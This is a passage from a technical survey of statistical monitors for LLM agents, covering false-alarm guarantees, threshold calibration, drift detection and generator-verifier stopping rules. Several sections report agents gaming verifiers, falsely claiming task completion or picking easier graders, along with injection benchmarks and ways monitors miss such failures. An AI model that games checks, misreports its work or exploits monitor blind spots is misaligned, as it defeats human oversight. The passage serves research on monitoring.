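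Rules that applied a cut-off to a single signal, such as confidence, did worse, saving less than the fixed budget in 13 of the 15 combinations even with a choice of four signals. A signal that sometimes indicates confidence in a wrong answer needs a very cautious cut-off to stay within 5%, and then the rule rarely stops anything early. Sadhuka and colleagues found something similar for raw verifier scores. The learned rule gained from combining signals. On the mathematics problems with Qwen3, the best single group of features saved 22.2%, less than the fixed budget's 24.9%.

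The fixed budget suggests a baseline that both agent studies lacked. It would ignore the verifier and flag every run that exceeds a step limit set from successful calibration runs. Because e-valuator also uses run length as evidence, this baseline would help show how much the verifier contributes.

Dong and colleagues also found that the statistical test can matter more than the stopping rule. Replacing the exact binomial test with Hoeffding's inequality, a looser bound, cut the learned rule's average saving from 22.7% to 0.9%. A comparison of two monitors is therefore fair only if their thresholds come from equally tight tests.

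#### A cut-off that rises over time

Wang, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Thinking*, offer a compromise between a constant cut-off and a classifier for every step. Their method stops a reasoning model when its confidence passes an upper cut-off, and gives up on the problem when confidence falls below a lower one. A constant lower cut-off would miss many hopeless problems, because the model's confidence may simply fail to rise. The lower cut-off therefore increases with the number of tokens used so far, $\omega_t$:

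$$\lambda_-(t) = l + \frac{u - l}{1 + e^{-c(\omega_t - sB)}}.$$

Here $B$ is the maximum number of tokens, $l$ and $u$ are the lowest and highest values the cut-off can approach, $s$ sets when it rises, and $c$ sets how steeply. For example, with $l = 0$, $u = 0.8$, $s = 0.5$ and $cB = 10$, the cut-off is 0.06 after a quarter of the tokens, 0.4 after half and 0.74 after three quarters. If the model's confidence stays at 0.5, the method stops the model after about 55% of the tokens. A constant cut-off of 0.4 would let it use all of them.

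Wang and colleagues set both cut-offs by upper-confidence-bound control. In tests on competition problems with 50 calibration examples, the error rates stayed below their limits, but often exceeded those limits without the correction for sample size. The guarantee assumes that the risk moves in only one direction as each parameter changes, which the researchers did not prove.

The lower cut-off was most useful when many problems were beyond the model. It added little to the upper cut-off when solvable problems outnumbered unsolvable ones three to one, but it reached similar accuracy with fewer tokens when the numbers were equal or the ratio was reversed. The most efficient confidence signal varied with the risk level, so the method uses the calibration data to choose both the signal and the cut-off.

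An agent monitor could apply the same kind of curve to a verifier's score. The curve would adapt to scores that change over time and need only a few parameters, but the monitor would still evaluate each score separately.

### How long a failure has to develop

Remembering earlier steps can help only if the run continues for a while after things go wrong. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, measured how much this matters. The monitors in this study don't use a verifier. They learn from successful runs what normal steps look like, and then measure how unusual each new step is. One monitor judges every step separately. The other predicts each step from the earlier ones and accumulates its surprise $z_t$:

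$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + z_t - \kappa),$$

where $\kappa$ is an allowance for normal variation. In runs with artificially inserted failures, the advantage of the monitor with memory grew with the number of steps left after the failure began:

| Steps left after the failure began | Extra share of failures caught by the monitor with memory |
|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 9 percentage points |
| 4 to 8 | 14 percentage points |
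| 9 or more | 40 percentage points |

Of 1,002 such failures, the monitor with memory caught 273 that the monitor without memory missed, and the monitor without memory caught 57 that the other missed. But the monitor without memory ranked runs better on two datasets of short runs, with AUCs of 0.848 against 0.777 on one and 0.665 against 0.556 on the other.

E-valuator may also be slow to detect a failure after a good start. The running total $C_t$ in the formula never falls below zero, so a good start does not count in a run's favour later. A likelihood ratio has no such floor, so early high scores can delay an alarm. In the example with low and high scores, four low scores in a row raise the evidence from 1 to 39 and trigger an alarm at 20. After five high scores, the evidence is down to 0.095, and it takes six low scores to reach 20. This delay is correct if failing runs produce a mixture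 of scores from the beginning, but too long if a run goes well for five steps and then breaks down. An exact likelihood ratio would account for such breakdowns, but a logistic regression may not. An operator could reset the evidence to 1 whenever it falls lower. It would then no longer be an e-process, but a PAC threshold would still be valid for it.

Dubey also tested the monitor with memory on 1,882 runs from AFTraj-2K, a dataset collected by another group. The monitor's AUC was 0.745, but at a false alarm budget of 5% it caught only 4.8% of the failures, about as many as flagging 5% of all runs at random would catch. This can happen even with an AUC near 0.75. For example, if a quarter of successful runs looked worse than every failed run and the rest looked better, the AUC would be 0.75, but the monitor could not catch any failures without also flagging that quarter.

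The poor result appears to be mainly due to timing. Of the failed runs, 61% ended within three steps of the first error, and neither monitor caught any of these. In runs that lasted at least nine more steps after the error, the monitor with memory caught 50.9% of the failures and the other caught 17.0%, but only 53 of the 771 failed runs were that long. On another outside dataset, ATBench, the same monitor had a similar AUC of 0.779 but caught 31.1% of the unsafe runs.

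### When modelling the score history pays

E-valuator is most useful when the agent keeps working for many steps after its first mistake, the verifier's individual scores are informative but noisy, and there are a few hundred labelled runs with plenty of both successes and failures. A coding agent with a cheap judge may meet these conditions. A simple cut-off works best with a verifier trained to recognise the exact problem the operator cares about, so that one bad score is close to decisive. It is also safer when an agent rarely fails, because there are too few failures to train e-valuator's classifiers. If normal scores merely rise or fall during a run, a cut-off that changes over time may be enough.

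An operator can choose between the two methods after setting a threshold for each, using half of the permitted error probability $\delta$ per threshold. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, both monitors keep their false alarm rates within the limit, so the operator can pick whichever catches more failures among calibration runs that the classifiers have not seen. With e-valuator's settings for a 5% target, halving $\delta$ raises the minimum number of successful runs needed to set a threshold from 116 to 131.

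Dong and colleagues tested this kind of selection for reasoning models, using calibration data to choose between the learned rule and the fixed budget. Selection saved 23.7% of the tokens on average, slightly more than using either method everywhere. It performed badly only on a benchmark with 99 calibration questions. There, one of the models saved 7.6% with selection, compared with 19.2% with the learned rule alone, because the stricter test ruled out the most efficient thresholds.

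## When the guarantee fails

Every threshold fitted to past runs depends on new successful trajectories coming from the same distribution as the successful ones in the calibration set. The PAC threshold also requires the runs to be independent. Conformal risk control needs only exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the old and new runs is equally likely. The universal threshold $1/\alpha$ also depends on past runs, because in practice the likelihood ratio is estimated from them.

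The assumption does not cover failed runs, so the limit on false alarms still holds if the agent starts to fail in new ways, although the monitor may catch fewer failures. The limit no longer holds when the verifier starts to score successful runs differently.

### The limit is an average over tasks

Even if nothing changes, the limit applies only to successful runs as a whole. Here is an invented example:

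| Tasks | Attempted | Solved | Solved but flagged | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 500 | 400 | 4 | 1% |
| Hard | 500 | 100 | 21 | 21% |
| All | 1,000 | 500 | 25 | 5% |

The monitor stops fewer than 5% of correct solutions overall, as required, but it stops one in five of those to hard tasks. Hard tasks account for only a fifth of all correct solutions, so these stops add just 4 percentage points to the overall rate. A limit of $\alpha$ on the overall rate allows a rate of up to $\alpha/p$ in a group that makes up a share $p$ of the correct solutions, or 25% for the hard tasks here.

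*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* found this kind of concentration on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which tool results contain hidden instructions meant to hijack the agent. The monitors predicted whether the agent would carry out these instructions, so an alarm was false if the agent did not. One monitor, with its threshold set to limit false alarms to 5%, raised them in 2.7% of the test cases overall, but in 14.3% of those involving Slack (2 of 14).

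The operator can fix this by setting a separate threshold for each group of tasks, using only successful runs from that group. The operator must be able to assign each task to a group, for example by topic, before knowing the outcome. If the error rate in every group stays within 5%, so does the error rate in any mixture of groups.

Setting a separate threshold for each group requires more data. With e-valuator's settings for a 5% target, each group needs at least 116 successful runs. An agent that solves a fifth of the hard tasks has to attempt about 580 of them to supply that many. Each additional threshold also adds a chance of a bad calibration set. To keep the total chance at 0.5% across five groups, the operator must limit each group's chance to 0.1%, which raises the minimum to 151 successful runs per group, or 755 in all.

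*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) applied separate thresholds to different types of argument in an agent's tool calls. An error was an argument that untrusted text had changed against the user's wishes and that the monitor let through. Arguments that determine where an action goes, such as a recipient or an account, made up about 12% of the total, so a 1% limit on the average error rate could permit errors in about 8% of them. On the benchmark InjecAgent, a monitor with a 10% limit on the average had an overall error rate of 2.9%, yet it let through every attacked argument of this type. With separate thresholds and a 1% limit, the error rate for these arguments was at most 0.3%.

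Very rare groups cannot have their own guarantee. With $n$ calibration cases, the method of Rahman and colleagues cannot certify any limit below $1/(n+1)$. They had at most 22 examples of credentials per calibration set, and the lowest limit they could certify averaged between 6.7% and 63.6%, depending on the language model. They therefore pool the rarest groups, and the guarantee for those groups is again an average.

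### Changed tasks, agents and verifiers

In the example, the false alarm rate rises towards 21% if hard tasks become more common. It can also rise if the agent improves. Suppose a new version solves 200 of the hard tasks instead of 100, and the verifier scores successful runs of each kind as before. The monitor now flags 4 successful runs on easy tasks and 42 on hard ones. That is 46 of 600, or 7.7%. The rate is higher because more of the agent's successes are now on hard tasks, where good work more often gets low scores. Using separate thresholds for easy and hard tasks would prevent this increase.

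They would not help if successful runs of the same kind started to score differently. On AgentDojo, *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* set thresholds from 100 calibration cases, with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate would be at most 10%. On 75 test cases with different user tasks, three monitors had false alarm rates between 18.7% and 20.0%. If the test cases had come from the same distribution as the calibration cases, the probability of a rate of 18.7% or more would have been only 0.17%. Two monitors read the agent's internal activations, but the third used only visible information, so the problem was not specific to activations. Liang and colleagues' coding monitor also far exceeded its target when they moved it to harder tasks.

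A new verifier version can do the same damage. If it scores every run slightly lower, more good runs fall below a fixed cut-off. An operator who uses a hosted model may not know when the version changes. Lee, Kim and Park used a commercial model through its provider's interface in *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?* (2026), and report that they could not tell which version they were using. An easy precaution is to keep some old trajectories and have the verifier rescore them periodically. This needs no new labels, but it detects only changes in the verifier, not changes in the agent or its tasks.

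#### Longer trajectories

Longer runs give the score more chances to cross the threshold. Suppose successful runs last 16 steps, each step has the same independent chance of a false alarm, and 5% of runs trigger one. If new tasks take 50 steps, the false alarm rate per run rises to about 15%, even though the distribution of scores at each step hasn't changed.

According to Schirmer and colleagues, one advantage of a constant cut-off is that its calibration data need not cover every run length. The operator can apply it at step 50 even if no calibration run got that far, whereas e-valuator has no classifier for that step. This makes the cut-off easier to use, but its false alarm rate at step 50 is still unknown. With either method, the operator can turn the monitor off after the longest calibrated length. Extra steps then cannot add false alarms, but the monitor misses any failure that becomes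 visible later.

### Agents that optimise against the verifier

Some agents use the verifier to choose their actions, for example by generating several candidate steps and keeping the one with the best score. This can make the monitor useless even when the limit on false alarms still holds.

In the example with low and high scores, a step gets a low score with probability 0.2 on successful runs and 0.5 on unsuccessful ones. If the agent starts generating two candidates for every step and keeping the one with the higher score, and this does not change which runs succeed, the probabilities fall to 0.04 and 0.25, because a step gets a low score only if both candidates do. If the monitor still uses the old likelihood ratios and an alarm threshold of 20, its power in runs of ten steps falls from 45% to 4%, and its false alarm rate falls to almost zero.

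Refitting the monitor to runs that use the same selection would raise its power to 51%, because low scores are now much rarer on good runs than on bad ones. In this example, the monitor can therefore handle a fixed search procedure if the calibration runs include it. Training an agent on the verifier's scores is harder to handle, because every update changes the agent and can lead it to make errors that the verifier does not detect.

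Lee and colleagues ran a stress test of this kind. Their agent designed machine-learning models and explained its choices, for instance by claiming that a certain input was important. The verifier reversed each claim, ran the model again and measured how much accuracy fell. The score was the average fall, so an agent could raise it by leaving out claims whose reversal made no difference.

Lee and colleagues first measured the verifier's influence on the search by dividing its average contribution to the agent's objective by the standard deviation of accuracy across the designs. In the original setup, this ratio was between 0.007 and 0.089, so the verifier had too little influence for the absence of gaming to prove anything. They then raised the ratio to as much as 63.7, and the agent still did not make fewer claims. When told to make fewer, it cut them by 18% to 35% on four of the six tasks.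 They therefore don't treat the result as evidence of a robust verifier. The agent's feedback did not include the number of claims, and the agent had at most 38 attempts to discover that it could game the verifier by making fewer.

Letting the agent query the verifier before submitting had a clearer effect. On four of the six tasks, it made fewer claims and a larger share of them passed. On a credit-scoring task, the share that passed rose from 40% to 50%, while the verifier's score on held-out data fell from 0.034 to 0.016. Anyone who saw only the pass rate would have thought the explanations had improved. The evidence is preliminary because it covers one verifier and one language model, with three runs per condition, and part of the fall may come from how the score treats small designs. This verifier also checks explanations rather than the steps that an agent monitor's verifier scores.

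### Wrong labels

The guarantee applies to runs labelled successful, whether or not the label is right. Suppose the calibration set contains 300 runs labelled successful, but five of them are failures with more evidence against them than any true success. With e-valuator's settings for a 5% target, only four of the 300 may exceed the threshold, so the threshold must be at least as high as the evidence against the weakest of the five, meaning the one with the least evidence against it. Mislabelling 1.7% of the runs is therefore enough to make the monitor miss every failure with less evidence against it than that one.

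The opposite error, rejecting correct solutions, breaks the limit on false alarms. Suppose a strict answer checker rejects 10% of correct solutions because of their unusual format, and the verifier also gives them low scores. These solutions are missing from the calibration runs labeled successful. If the monitor flags half of them and 5% of the other correct solutions, its false alarm rate among all correct solutions is 9.5%.

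*Conformal Selective Acting* tested how random label errors affect a system that either acts on a model's answer or abstains. The system's guarantee refers to the labels it observes. When 20% of the labels were flipped at random, the error rate stayed below the 30% target, but the system acted on only 35.0% of the answers, down from 59.8%.

Cheating produces systematic errors in calibration labels. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (2026) studied agents in a simulated household that let them choose an easier grader or falsely claim to have completed a task. If an operator used such a grader to label calibration runs, cheated runs would count as successes. E-valuator's classifiers would then learn to treat the scores of cheated runs as signs of success, and the monitor would limit alarms on new cheated runs just as it does on honest work. Adding calibration data labeled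 by the same grader would not fix this.

### Several attempts at one task

Repeated attempts at the same task tend to resemble one another, so they provide less information than the same number of separate tasks. Suppose 300 successful calibration runs consist of ten attempts at each of 30 tasks, and all ten attempts at a task have the same highest evidence. The set then contains only 30 independent values, but E-valuator's calculation assumes 300. With a 5% target, the false alarm rate should exceed 4.5% in at most 0.5% of calibration sets. In this example, it exceeds 4.5% in 25% of them.

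*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* therefore counts tasks instead of attempts or steps. A 5% limit with 95% confidence requires at least 59 independent safe cases. The paper had only 23 on a benchmark of web agents using business software. Although its activation monitor had an AUC of 0.87, it set no threshold there, even for a 10% limit.

Repeated attempts at a task also raise the chance of a false alarm, just as repeated checks of one run do. A 5% chance per attempt can grow to 40% over ten safe attempts. If every alarm sends the task to a person, the relevant rate is the false alarm rate per task. The operator can control this rate by treating all the attempts at a task as one long run and calibrating on the highest evidence among them.

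### What calibration cannot supply

A monitor can meet its false-alarm guarantee even when the verifier is useless. If the scores of successful and unsuccessful runs follow the same distribution, any rule based on those scores flags both groups equally often. A monitor with a 5% false-alarm limit then catches at most 5% of the failures, no more than random flagging would.

The same argument limits power when only some failures look like successes. Suppose that 40% of failures have scores with the same distribution as those of successful runs, perhaps because the agent confidently reports a wrong result. A monitor with a 5% limit on false alarms catches at most 5% of these. Even if it catches all the others, its power is at most $0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 62\%$. Raising this maximum requires a verifier with different information, such as a test result, rather than a better threshold or more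 calibration data.

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, studied a related limit for systems that may withhold an answer. The goal is to keep the error rate among the released answers at or below $\alpha$. If the model's own error rate $\mu$ is higher than that, the system must withhold at least a share

$$\frac{\mu - \alpha}{1 - \alpha}$$

of its answers. For example, suppose a model gets 60 of 100 answers right and the target is 10%. Even with a perfect score, the system can release at most about 67 answers, the 60 correct ones and about 7 wrong ones. It has to withhold the other third.

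With real scores, guarantees were rarely possible. Kotte tested 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target, using six open-weight models and targets of 20% or less. The best of three methods found a threshold with a guarantee in only 80 of them. Of these, 72 were among the 88 combinations in which the errors varied little from case to case. Thresholds were easy to certify for extracting data into a fixed format, where the models' average error was 3%. No threshold qualified on a question-answering dataset with an 80% error rate, even at a 20% target. All the thresholds that qualified met their targets on test data from the same dataset.

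### Recalibration and weighting

The most direct response to a change is to collect new labelled runs and reset the threshold. The operator can keep e-valuator's old classifiers and use all the new successes to set the threshold, because the PAC guarantee holds for any method of computing evidence that was fixed before the new runs. For a 5% target and an agent that succeeds 60% of the time, this takes about 194 labelled runs instead of 387. The old classifiers may have less power on the new tasks, but the guarantee still holds.

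A monitor that stops runs makes the new data misleading, because nobody learns whether a stopped run would have succeeded. Suppose the monitor stops the worst-looking 5% of successful runs, and the operator resets the threshold so that it flags 5% of the successes that remain. The new threshold flags 9.75% of all successful runs. If the operator resets it the same way again, the rate rises to 14.3%. To avoid this, the operator must let a random sample of runs finish regardless of alarms and recalibrate only on those.

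Kotte found a similar need for complete feedback. A threshold set on one dataset and used on another exceeded its error-rate limit in 14 of 16 cases, and so did a method that adjusted the threshold after each answer. A third method, which also received feedback on whether the withheld answers were correct, never exceeded the limit. It releases an answer only when there is enough evidence that the error rate is within the limit, and on easier data it released 65% to 97% of the answers. Kotte proves that no method that releases answers can guarantee staying within the limit when the data can change arbitrarily if it receives feedback only on the answers it releases.

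If only the mix of tasks has changed, the existing calibration runs can be reweighted instead of labeling new ones. Weighted conformal methods weight each run by the new share of its task type divided by the old share. In the earlier example, hard tasks made up 20% of successful runs. If that share rises to 50%, each successful run on a hard task gets a weight of $0.5/0.2 = 2.5$, and each on an easy task gets $0.5/0.8 = 0.625$. The uneven weights make the data less informative, so 300 calibration successes provide about as much information as 192 equally weighted ones.

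The operator needs a sample of the new tasks to estimate the weights, but the sample does not need labels. The success rate and the distribution of scores must stay the same for each type of task, so weighting cannot correct for a new agent or verifier. It also cannot cover a type of task that is missing from the calibration set.

### Monitors that detect drift

An operator can also use an e-process to check whether the calibration is still valid, with the null hypothesis that nothing has changed. A conformal test martingale ranks each new case against the earlier ones and turns the rank into a number $p$ between 0 and 1, which is low if the case looks unusual. If the cases are exchangeable, $p$ is equally likely to be anywhere in that range. A bet that pays $1.5 - p$ per dollar staked is therefore fair, and it makes money when new cases look more unusual than old ones.

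An agent monitor could rank each new successful run by its highest evidence. If every new run fell in the more unusual half, the gambler's wealth would grow by about 24% per run and reach 20 after about 14 runs. Smaller changes take longer to detect.

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) combines such a martingale with weighting. Its main martingale compares predictions with outcomes and adjusts its weights when the mix of inputs changes. A second martingale uses only the inputs. If both raise an alarm, the inputs have changed too much for weighting to correct. If only the main one does, the relationship between inputs and outcomes has probably changed. The weighted version avoided the alarms that ordinary martingales raised for harmless changes.

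Detection is slow compared with how quickly an agent can do damage. On three datasets of tabular data, with a 1% limit on false alarms, WATCH took an average of 116 to 190 cases to detect a harmful change, while a method that tracked the error rate directly took 537 to 803. The main martingale also needs a label for every new case. An operator could monitor unlabelled scores instead, but those also shift when the agent's success rate changes, a change that doesn't affect the limit on false alarms.

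Drift monitors also rely on assumptions. After publication, Prinster and colleagues corrected their main theorem by adding the condition that each new case may depend on which cases came before it but not on their order. An agent that keeps a memory of its most recent runs could violate this condition.

Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, show how badly a drift monitor can fail when its assumptions don't hold. They studied forecasts that each cover 96 time steps, with consecutive forecasts sharing 95 of their outcome values. In simulations with no change to detect, a martingale with a 5% false-alarm limit raised an alarm in 2 or 3 of 60 runs when the outcomes were independent, and in 58 or 59 when they overlapped. Using only every 96th forecast restored the guarantee when the scoring rule was fixed and correct. Repeated attempts at one agent task could create the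 same kind of dependence.

Han and colleagues also found that continually adapting a model to new data masked a lasting change from its monitor. The errors of a frozen copy of the model stayed high, which made the change easier to detect. An operator who recalibrates often should therefore keep an unchanged version of the monitor for comparison.

A drift monitor cannot detect every change. *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales* (2026) proves that a martingale based on a score cannot detect a change that leaves the score's distribution the same. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) shows that this can happen even when the change is drastic and the score uses full knowledge of the original distribution. For false alarms, the operator can avoid this problem by monitoring the highest evidence value that each successful run reaches. A change that leaves the distribution of that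 value the same cannot alter the false alarm rate at a fixed threshold. The power to detect failed runs could still fall sharply without the operator noticing, because it depends on the scores of those runs.

A drift monitor does not need exchangeability if the operator has an explicit model of what should happen next. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko et al., 2026) describes a method for betting against a model that gives a range of plausible probabilities for each next event. In one example, the model says that a robot's move succeeds with a probability between 0.65 and 0.85. A bet that pays 1.1 for success and 0.4 for failure is acceptable against the whole range, because its expected payoff is at most $0.85 \times 1.1 + 0.15 \times 0.4 = 0.995$. If the true probability is 0.95, the gambler's wealth grows by about 4.6% per move and reaches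 20 after about 67 moves. To use this method for an agent's verifier, the operator would have to state how likely each score is on a successful run, given the scores before it, and the operator of a black-box verifier does not have that information.

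## Controlling other errors: missed failures, wrong acceptances and long streams of decisions

Even when every assumption holds, an operator cannot use a limit on false alarms alone to judge how far to trust an alarm, because that also depends on how often the agent fails. The limit also does not restrict how many failures the monitor misses. Some systems accept answers instead of raising alarms, and for them the serious mistake is accepting a wrong one. Guarantees exist for each of these errors, but they need different data.

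### How far to trust an alarm

Suppose a monitor flags 5% of successful runs and 50% of unsuccessful ones. The two agents that Schirmer and colleagues tested on MATH solved 90% and 26% of the problems. In 1,000 runs of each, such a monitor would produce these results:

| Share of runs that succeed | False alarms | Correct alarms | Share of alarms that are false | Share of unflagged runs that fail |
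|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45 | 50 | 47% | 6% |
| 26% | 13 | 370 | 3% | 60% |

Although the false alarm rate is 5% for both agents, almost half of the alarms for the stronger agent are false. Alarms for the weaker agent are nearly always right, but the absence of an alarm means little.

In general, if a share $\pi_1$ of runs succeed and $\pi_0$ fail, and the false alarm rate is $r$, then

$$\text{share of alarms that are false} = \frac{\pi_1 r}{\pi_1 r + \pi_0 \cdot \text{power}}.$$

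To bring this share down to 10% for the stronger agent at the same power, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.6%. With e-valuator's settings, a limit that strict requires more than 1,300 successful runs to set the threshold. A stricter threshold also lowers the power, so the rate would have to fall even further. If an operator keeps the same limit while the agent improves, a growing share of the alarms will be false.

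### Limiting missed failures

A cut-off on the verifier's raw score misses a failed run if none of the run's scores falls below it. Raising the cut-off catches more failures and adds false alarms. To limit missed failures, Schirmer and colleagues apply conformal risk control to the $n_0$ failed runs in the calibration set and choose the lowest cut-off that meets the limit $\beta$:

$$\hat\lambda = \min\left\{\lambda : \frac{n_0}{n_0+1}\,\hat R_{\text{miss}}(\lambda) + \frac{1}{n_0+1} \le \beta\right\}.$$

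Here $\hat R_{\text{miss}}(\lambda)$ is the share of those runs that the cut-off misses. With 100 failed runs and a 10% limit, the cut-off may miss at most nine. This bound holds on average over calibration sets, and upper-confidence-bound control gives a version that holds with high probability.

On MATH, the missed detection rate stayed within its limit, but strict limits led to many false alarms. False alarms were more common for Claude Haiku 4.5 than for Mistral-7B, which Schirmer and colleagues link to Claude's larger share of correct solutions. That share cannot be the direct cause, since the false alarm rate is calculated only over successful runs. A strong model's remaining mistakes may look more like correct solutions, or Claude may have made so few mistakes that the calibration had to be more cautious.

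#### Can e-valuator do the same?

A user can make sequential tests such as e-valuator control missed detections instead of false alarms by swapping the two hypotheses, but this changes what the monitor does. Sadhuka and colleagues noted this option in the May 2026 revision of their paper, two months before Schirmer and colleagues wrote that such tests can control only the false alarm rate.

After the swap, the null hypothesis is that the run will fail, and the test rejects it when there is strong evidence of success. A rejection therefore clears a run instead of flagging it. The test limits the share of failed runs that it clears by mistake, but the monitor has to wait until the end to flag every run that it has not cleared, so it can no longer stop a bad run early.

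In the example with low and high scores, a swapped test with a 10% limit clears a run once the evidence of failure $M_t$ drops to 0.1. In runs of ten steps, it clears 5% of failed runs and 54% of successful ones. The other 46% of successful runs end with a flag.

The operator can keep early alarms by setting e-valuator's usual threshold from failed runs. The PAC guarantee depends only on ranks, so it has a mirror image:

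1. For each of the $n_0$ failed runs in the second half of the calibration set, compute the highest evidence, and sort these values from lowest to highest.
2. Find the highest position $k$ for which $P(\text{Bin}(n_0, \beta) \le k - 1) \le \delta$.
3. Flag a new run as soon as its evidence reaches the value in position $k$.

With probability at least $1 - \delta$, this monitor misses at most a share $\beta$ of failed runs. The threshold can be too high only if fewer than $k$ of the calibration values lie at or below the $\beta$-quantile of the highest evidence on failed runs, and step 2 limits the probability of that to $\delta$. The tie rule is now reversed, so the alarm must go off when the evidence equals the threshold. Otherwise, the monitor could miss many tied failures. If there are too few failed runs for any $k$ to qualify, the monitor must flag every run.

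So Schirmer and colleagues are right about e-valuator as published, but the restriction is not inherent in the method. The real obstacle is often a shortage of failures. If the operator divides a 5% target between $\beta$ and $\delta$ as e-valuator does for false alarms, and again uses half of the labelled runs for the threshold, the totals are roughly:

| Share of runs that succeed | Labelled runs for a 5% limit on false alarms | Labelled runs for a 5% limit on missed failures |
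|---|---|---|
| 90% | 258 | 2,320 |
| 26% | 892 | 314 |

#### Two thresholds

Reducing missed failures can cause many more false alarms, even with exact likelihood ratios. In the ten-step example, cutting the share of failures missed from 55% to at most 10% requires lowering the threshold from 20 to about 2.3, which raises the share of successes flagged from 1.5% to 34%.

An operator who needs a limit on both errors can use both kinds of threshold and send the runs in between to a person. With an upper threshold of 9.7, which keeps the false alarm rate below 5%, the example gives:

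| | Highest evidence at least 9.7: stop | In between: review | Below 2.3: accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 4% | 30% | 66% |
| Unsuccessful runs | 56% | 34% | 10% |

A better verifier would leave fewer runs in the middle column.

### Searching until the verifier accepts

In many systems, a generator proposes a candidate, a verifier scores it, and the generator uses the feedback to make its next proposal. The loop ends when a proposal looks good enough. In *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops*, Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut (2026) ask when such a loop can stop safely. They count a proposal as correct if it would pass the oracle, a check that takes more resources than the verifier and that the loop does not run.

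Repeated attempts make wrong acceptances more likely, just as repeated checks add false alarms. The risk of wrong acceptance can rise further if the generator learns from the feedback, because it may learn to produce errors that the verifier fails to detect.

The null hypothesis is now that the proposal is wrong. Each round brings a new proposal and therefore a new hypothesis, so the loop cannot multiply its evidence from round to round as an agent monitor does. Hegazy and colleagues instead limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of wrong proposals among those accepted, counting a run that accepts nothing as zero. For a loop that stops at its first acceptance, this rate is the probability that it accepts a proposal and the proposal is wrong. A 10% limit would therefore allow every accepted proposal to be wrong if the loop accepted something in only one run out of ten.

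#### Index betting

The method needs an e-value for each proposal, even though the likelihood ratio is only an estimate. It uses logs of past runs in which the oracle has labelled every proposal. Suppose that $m$ of the logged proposals from the same round were wrong. Let $W_t$ be the latest few verifier scores of the current run, $W_1, \ldots, W_m$ the corresponding scores for the wrong proposals in the logs, and $\hat L$ an estimate of how much more probable such scores are for a correct proposal than for a wrong one. The e-value is

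$$E_t = (m+1)\,\frac{\hat L(W_t)}{\hat L(W_t) + \hat L(W_1) + \cdots + \hat L(W_m)}.$$

Forré and Brenner's correction for simulated data has the same form. Hegazy and colleagues add a way to learn $\hat L$ from the same logs. They evaluate each set of scores with an estimator fitted to all the other sets, and label the new proposal as wrong whenever they train on it. This treats the new proposal's scores exactly like the logged scores from wrong proposals.

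The e-value, like Forré and Brenner's, is valid because the new proposal's expected share of the total is $1/(m+1)$ if the proposal is wrong. Hegazy and colleagues describe this as a bet on a position, or index, in a shuffled list. A gambler who cannot see which of the $m + 1$ sets of scores is new divides one dollar among the positions and gets back $m + 1$ times the stake on the new one. The estimated ratios determine only the stakes, so a bad estimate makes the gambler bet badly but does not make the odds unfair.

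Suppose the logs contain 99 wrong proposals with an average estimated ratio of 1, and the new proposal has an estimated ratio of 30. The e-value is $100 \times 30/129 \approx 23$. If the estimator overstated every ratio tenfold, the e-value would be the same.

The e-value cannot exceed $m + 1$, so strong evidence requires many logged mistakes. Apart from estimation error, its expected logarithm for correct proposals is at most $\mathbb{E}_{\text{wrong}}[L^2]/(m+1)$ below that of the exact likelihood ratio $L$, so the loss is small when the logs are large. This bound requires $\mathbb{E}_{\text{wrong}}[L^2]$, the average of $L^2$ over wrong proposals, to be finite.

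#### Accepting several proposals

To turn the e-values into decisions, Hegazy and colleagues use a rule called online e-BH, a version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure for e-values that arrive one at a time. Each round $s$ gets a share $\gamma_s$ of the error allowance, and the shares add up to 1. After round $t$, the rule finds the largest number $k_t$ such that at least $k_t$ proposals satisfy

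$$E_s \ge \frac{1}{\alpha\,\gamma_s\,k_t},$$

and accepts those proposals. With ten rounds, equal shares and $\alpha = 10\%$, a single proposal needs an e-value of 100, but two proposals need only 50 each. A proposal with an e-value of 60 in round one therefore has to wait until another reaches 50, and then the loop accepts both.

The guarantee has a short proof. Each wrong proposal among the $k_t$ accepted ones adds $1/k_t$ to the share of wrong acceptances, and by the acceptance rule $1/k_t \le \alpha\,\gamma_s E_s$. Therefore

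$$\text{share of wrong acceptances} \le \sum_{s \text{ wrong}} \alpha\,\gamma_s E_s.$$

The e-value of a wrong proposal averages at most 1, so the expected value of the right-hand side is at most $\alpha$. This sum covers all rounds, so the bound holds whenever the loop stops. The bound does not require the rounds to be independent, so it holds even though the generator's proposals depend on earlier scores.

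#### Calibrating the schedule

The rule can be very strict. In a simulation by Hegazy and colleagues, loops lasted 50 rounds with equal shares, so at $\alpha = 10\%$ accepting a single proposal required an e-value of 500. Accepting five at once required e-values of at least 100 each, and accepting ten required at least 50 each. The logs contained 100 runs, which capped the e-values at 101, so the loop could not accept fewer than five proposals at once.

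Hegazy and colleagues therefore multiply all the shares by a factor $\lambda$, which they choose using a second set of labelled runs. A factor of 16 lowers the requirement for a single acceptance from 500 to about 31. For each labelled run, the loss is the highest proportion of wrong acceptances before the loop stops. They look for the largest factor that keeps the expected loss at or below $\alpha$.

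Ordinary conformal risk control requires that the loss never fall as $\lambda$ rises, but this loss can. For example, with a larger $\lambda$ the loop might accept a correct proposal in round three and stop, whereas with a smaller $\lambda$ it would continue and accept a wrong proposal in round eight. A simple fix is to replace the loss at each $\lambda$ with the highest loss at that $\lambda$ or any smaller one. This is safe, but a high loss at one $\lambda$ then carries over to every larger $\lambda$.

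The alternative, robust-core calibration, starts with the largest factor and works down. It keeps a factor if the worst loss among the factors kept so far, averaged over all runs including the new one, stays within $\alpha$. The new run's losses are unknown, so the method considers every possible value and selects the largest factor it would keep in every case. If no factor qualifies, the loop accepts nothing.

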